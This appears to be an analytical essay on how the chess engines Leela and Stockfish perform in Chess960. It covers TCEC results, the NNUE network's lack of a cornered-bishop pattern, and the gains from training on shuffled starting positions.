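The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) is one of the two leading competitions for chess programs, and Chess960 is among its four main tournaments each season, according to Chessdom's *Chess News*. Leela has done well there with little or no Chess960 training. In November 2020, Nay Lin Tun wrote, it was the only engine that had not yet lost a game in that season's Chess960 event. One of its network families had been trained on a few Chess960 positions, but the developers dropped the opening book containing them because it brought no improvement. J92-330, the network Leela used in the event, had apparently received even less of this training, if any.

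Feh objected that the other engines had the same handicap. Two of Leela's three rivals at that stage also used networks with no Chess960 training. The third, Komodo, had not been tuned for Chess960 and was much weaker in standard chess. Leela's unbeaten record against them shows that it was still strong in Chess960, but not whether it had lost 50 Elo, because its rivals may have lost as much or more.

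In 2023, Stockfish beat Leela in the Chess960 final by 15 wins to 12 with 23 draws, as Chess for All Ages reports. It had also beaten Leela in that season's Superfinal in standard chess, by 20 wins to 16 with 64 draws, according to the tournament records in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Stockfish scored 53% in Chess960 and 52% in standard chess, which correspond to leads of about 21 and 14 Elo.

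By then, Stockfish's network had trained on shuffled starting positions. Leela fell less far behind in Chess960 than one might expect if its own network was still essentially standard-trained. But 50 games are far too few to draw a conclusion from, since the margin of error on Stockfish's lead is about 70 Elo in either direction. The openings also differ, because TCEC often starts its Superfinal games from one-sided positions to avoid too many draws, and this affects how a difference in strength shows up in the score.

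### NNUE and the bishop in the corner

Stockfish's development provides much better measurements, because its programmers test each change over thousands of games. Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that experts wrote by hand, with separate terms for features such as king safety and passed pawns. Stockfish 12 introduced the evaluation network NNUE and used it by default, according to its release notes.

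NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", with the initials reversed. A move changes only a few of the network's piece-placement inputs, so the program can adjust the sums in the first layer instead of recomputing them. This makes the network fast enough to evaluate millions of positions a second on ordinary processors.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports two large tests in which the network added about 90 Elo in standard chess. In Chess960 it added almost nothing, according to Feh's posts in late 2020. The network had trained only on standard chess, while the hand-written evaluation had a term specifically for Chess960.

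This term applies when a bishop's own pawn shuts it into a corner, as a pawn on b2 does to a white bishop on a1. This can't happen in standard chess, because a bishop can reach a1 only through b2, so the b-pawn must already have moved or been captured, and no white pawn can return to b2. Standard games therefore contain no examples for a network to train on.

In Stockfish's code from late 2022, the hand-written evaluation penalized a cornered bishop by 150 internal units, or 200 if another piece blocked the pawn trapping it. The same evaluation counted a pawn as 208 units in the endgame, a value VandeVondele (2022) mentions in *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* when explaining a later change of scale. The penalty was therefore roughly three quarters of a pawn, or almost a whole pawn if the way out was blocked.

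In March 2021, a developer copied the term into the network's evaluation. Vizvezdenec (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210319-1058*, explains that the network didn't account for this important pattern because it hadn't trained on Chess960 games. In 10,000 Chess960 games against the uncorrected version, the corrected version won 2,226, lost 993 and drew 6,781, a score of 56.2% or about 43 Elo. A test in standard chess found no loss of strength.

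The benefit must have come almost entirely from the 420 of the 960 arrangements with a bishop in a corner, because the pattern can't arise from any other start. If the test used all arrangements equally often, the corrected version scored about 64% in those games, a lead of around 100 Elo. Both players start with the same arrangement in Chess960, so each had a cornered bishop, and the corrected version must have gained by freeing its own sooner or by keeping the opponent's shut in.

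Search alone had not solved the problem. Stockfish could easily calculate a line in which the b-pawn advances and the bishop comes out, but the network would score the resulting position little or no higher for the freed bishop. The search therefore would not favor that line unless it was deep enough to find that the trapped bishop led to a concrete loss.

The Stockfish test shows that a program can lose points because of cornered bishops even when it searches deeply, so the search-free transformer's tendency not to free them also looks more serious.

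A bishop that starts in the corner can be an advantage if the player opens its diagonal. Sadler (2021), in *Chess960 Superhumans!*, analyzes a TCEC game in which White has a bishop on a1. Moving the b-pawn opens the long diagonal for this bishop, whereas in standard chess White needs a pawn move and a bishop move to put a bishop on that diagonal. Sadler, a grandmaster, had the impression that engines outplay humans by even more in Chess960 than in standard chess. He would naturally have opened this game with 1. d4, the transformer's favorite first move, but the engine played 1. c4.

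Other testers got different results for the correction. In the forum discussion *SF just got +40 ELO patch!* (Uski, 2021), one set of games showed a gain of only 6 Elo and another showed about 40. The tester who found 6 Elo then reported 54 in a test without an opening book. Book moves may often have freed the bishops before the engines took over, which would explain why the gain depended on how the games began.

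After the correction, Stockfish beat Dragon 181–129 in 310 Chess960 games run by a tester in the same discussion, a lead of about 59 Elo. The correction became simpler within days. mstembera (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210327-1603*, tested a shorter version over 40,000 games and found no difference in strength. According to Stockfish's release notes, Stockfish 14, released later in 2021, gained a total of about 90 Elo in Chess960 at short time controls. The correction could account for around half of that gain.

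The missing bishop pattern reflects a lack of information about such bishops in standard chess, not a carried-over habit. The network's losses were still concentrated in particular positions, so concentrated losses alone are weak evidence that a network has come to value an old means for its own sake.

Engines with hand-written evaluations can have the opposite problem and lose a good habit when the pieces start on different squares. In *Does some of you change (or even discard) PST values*, another forum discussion, Rodent's developer reports that the engine readily takes space in the centre in standard chess but does so less readily in Chess960. Rodent has no large penalty for leaving a pawn on d2 or e2. It opens with 1. e4 in standard chess mainly because the move frees the bishop on f1, and its evaluation gives a high value to active bishops. If the bishops start elsewhere, that reason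 may disappear. The transformer, in contrast, kept playing d4 and c4 in most arrangements.

### Chess960 positions in the training data

In 2022, Stockfish's developers mixed a large share of double Chess960 positions into the last round of the network's training. They started from the existing network, so it kept what it had learned from standard chess. Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-3c0054ea9860.nnu* gives the results of the new network against the old one. The standard-chess Elo figures below are calculated from the published wins and losses, and the last two columns from the game results. A pair is two games from the same opening with the colours reversed.

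| Game and time control | Elo gain | New network's share of decisive games | Pairs won for each pair lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess, short | 1.2 | 50.3% | 1.03 |
| Standard chess, long | 3.1 | 50.8% | 1.09 |
| Chess960, short | 29.8 ± 3.4 | 63.5% | 2.06 |
| Chess960, long | 16.2 ± 2.5 | 62.1% | 2.08 |
| Double Chess960, short | 55.3 ± 3.9 | 68.0% | 2.98 |
| Double Chess960, long | 40.9 ± 3.0 | 68.0% | 3.64 |

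Each Chess960 and double Chess960 test had 10,000 games. The standard-chess tests had 135,008 games at the short time control and 28,864 at the long one.

The developers attribute the gains to the added positions, but they also changed the loss function and slightly adjusted how Stockfish scales the network's output. If the new loss function had made the network much better in general, it should have gained far more than 1 to 3 Elo in standard chess. The added positions are therefore the most likely cause of most of the improvement, although a test that changed only the data would be more conclusive. The new network was also no weaker in standard chess, so the old network's weakness came from its training data rather than from limited capacity.

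The new network gained more in double Chess960 than in Chess960. In Chess960, both sides start with the same arrangement, so an error in valuing some feature of it often cancels out at the start. If the network overvalues a cornered bishop, for instance, it does so for both sides. In double Chess960, exactly one side has a cornered bishop in about 49% of starting positions, and the error biases the evaluation from the first move.

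The training positions also fit double Chess960 better than Chess960. Only one in 960 double Chess960 starting arrangements is mirrored, as every Chess960 arrangement is. The network must therefore have gained most of its 30 Elo in Chess960 by applying what it had learned from asymmetrical positions to symmetrical ones.

Longer thinking times appear to reduce the benefit of the new data, from 29.8 to 16.2 Elo in Chess960 and from 55.3 to 40.9 in double Chess960. This may reflect more draws, which compress Elo differences, rather than deeper search repairing the old network's errors. In double Chess960, draws rose from 56% to 67%, but the new network won 68% of decisive games at both speeds, and its ratio of won to lost pairs increased.

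The results are less clear in Chess960. The new network's share of decisive games fell slightly, while its ratio of won to lost pairs hardly changed. Normalized Elo, which measures the lead relative to the spread of the results, fell from 59 to 44, compared with 97 to 93 in double Chess960. Longer search may have corrected some errors in Chess960, but in double Chess960 it seems mainly to have turned some of both sides' wins into draws. The short tests also used a slightly different scaling of the network's output, so thinking time wasn't the only difference.

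The old network probably had the hand-written correction for cornered bishops in these tests, because Stockfish's code included it in spring 2022. If so, the network learned more from the new data than that single pattern. Adding the correction's 43 Elo to the 30 from the new data suggests that standard training had weakened Stockfish by at least 70 Elo in Chess960 at short time controls. The two tests used different versions of the program, so adding the figures may not be accurate, but the total is similar to what forum members guessed for Leela.

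The improved training data reached users with Stockfish 15.1 in late 2022. The release notes mention gains of up to 50 Elo in double Chess960, close to the commit's results. The release also introduced a new network architecture, so comparing versions 15 and 15.1 doesn't isolate the effect of the data as well as the earlier test does.

By around the same time, the developers had removed the cornered-bishop correction from the network's evaluation, most likely because the new network had learned the pattern from examples and no longer needed the correction. Stockfish's code from late 2022 contains the term only in the old hand-written formula, which the program still used for some very one-sided positions. Stockfish 16.1 dropped that formula, according to its release notes, and this also removed the last cornered-bishop term. The developers explained in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical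 evaluation* that they removed the formula because it had become unimportant for playing strength but still made up about a quarter of the code.

Stockfish won Chess960 tournaments before it had a network trained on shuffled positions. Its version 15 release notes list victories in TCEC's fourth Chess960 event and in the Computer Chess Championship's Chess960 championship. A strong search and one hand-written correction were enough to beat its opponents, most of which had similar gaps.

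### Stockfish 18 and current Leela networks

Stockfish's training data continued to include shuffled starting positions. The file names that Next Chess Move lists for a later network include a double Chess960 set and a much larger collection of Leela's data. Current versions of Stockfish therefore no longer play Chess960 with a network trained only on standard chess.

Stockfish's release notes for version 18 (2026) report a gain of up to 46 Elo over version 17 and improved play in Chess960, but give no separate figure for Chess960. The new network's input includes which pieces are under threat as well as where they stand. This could help in unfamiliar arrangements, since an attack on a knight matters in much the same way wherever the pieces started. No published test measures that effect separately.

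Stockfish had won five Chess960 and two double Chess960 titles at TCEC by April 2026, according to Chessdom. In standard chess, Leela 0.33 finished second to Stockfish in 2025 with a score of 42.5%, but another engine, Reckless, replaced it in the 2026 Superfinal. These results don't show how much strength current Leela networks lose in Chess960. The most direct test would be to play the same network against the same opponents under both sets of rules, then repeat the Chess960 games after training it on shuffled starting positions, as Stockfish's developers did.

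Stockfish and Leela could agree closely on Chess960 positions and both be wrong. In *I Analyzed All 960 Freestyle chess Starting Positions with Stockfish 17*, a forum member evaluated every Chess960 starting position with both engines and found similar overall trends as the engines searched deeper. The forum member took this as a sign that the trends were real. But Stockfish has learned partly from Leela's evaluations since version 14, and its training now draws on more than 100 billion positions that Leela evaluated. If Leela misjudges some feature of the shuffled positions, Stockfish may have learned the same mistake.
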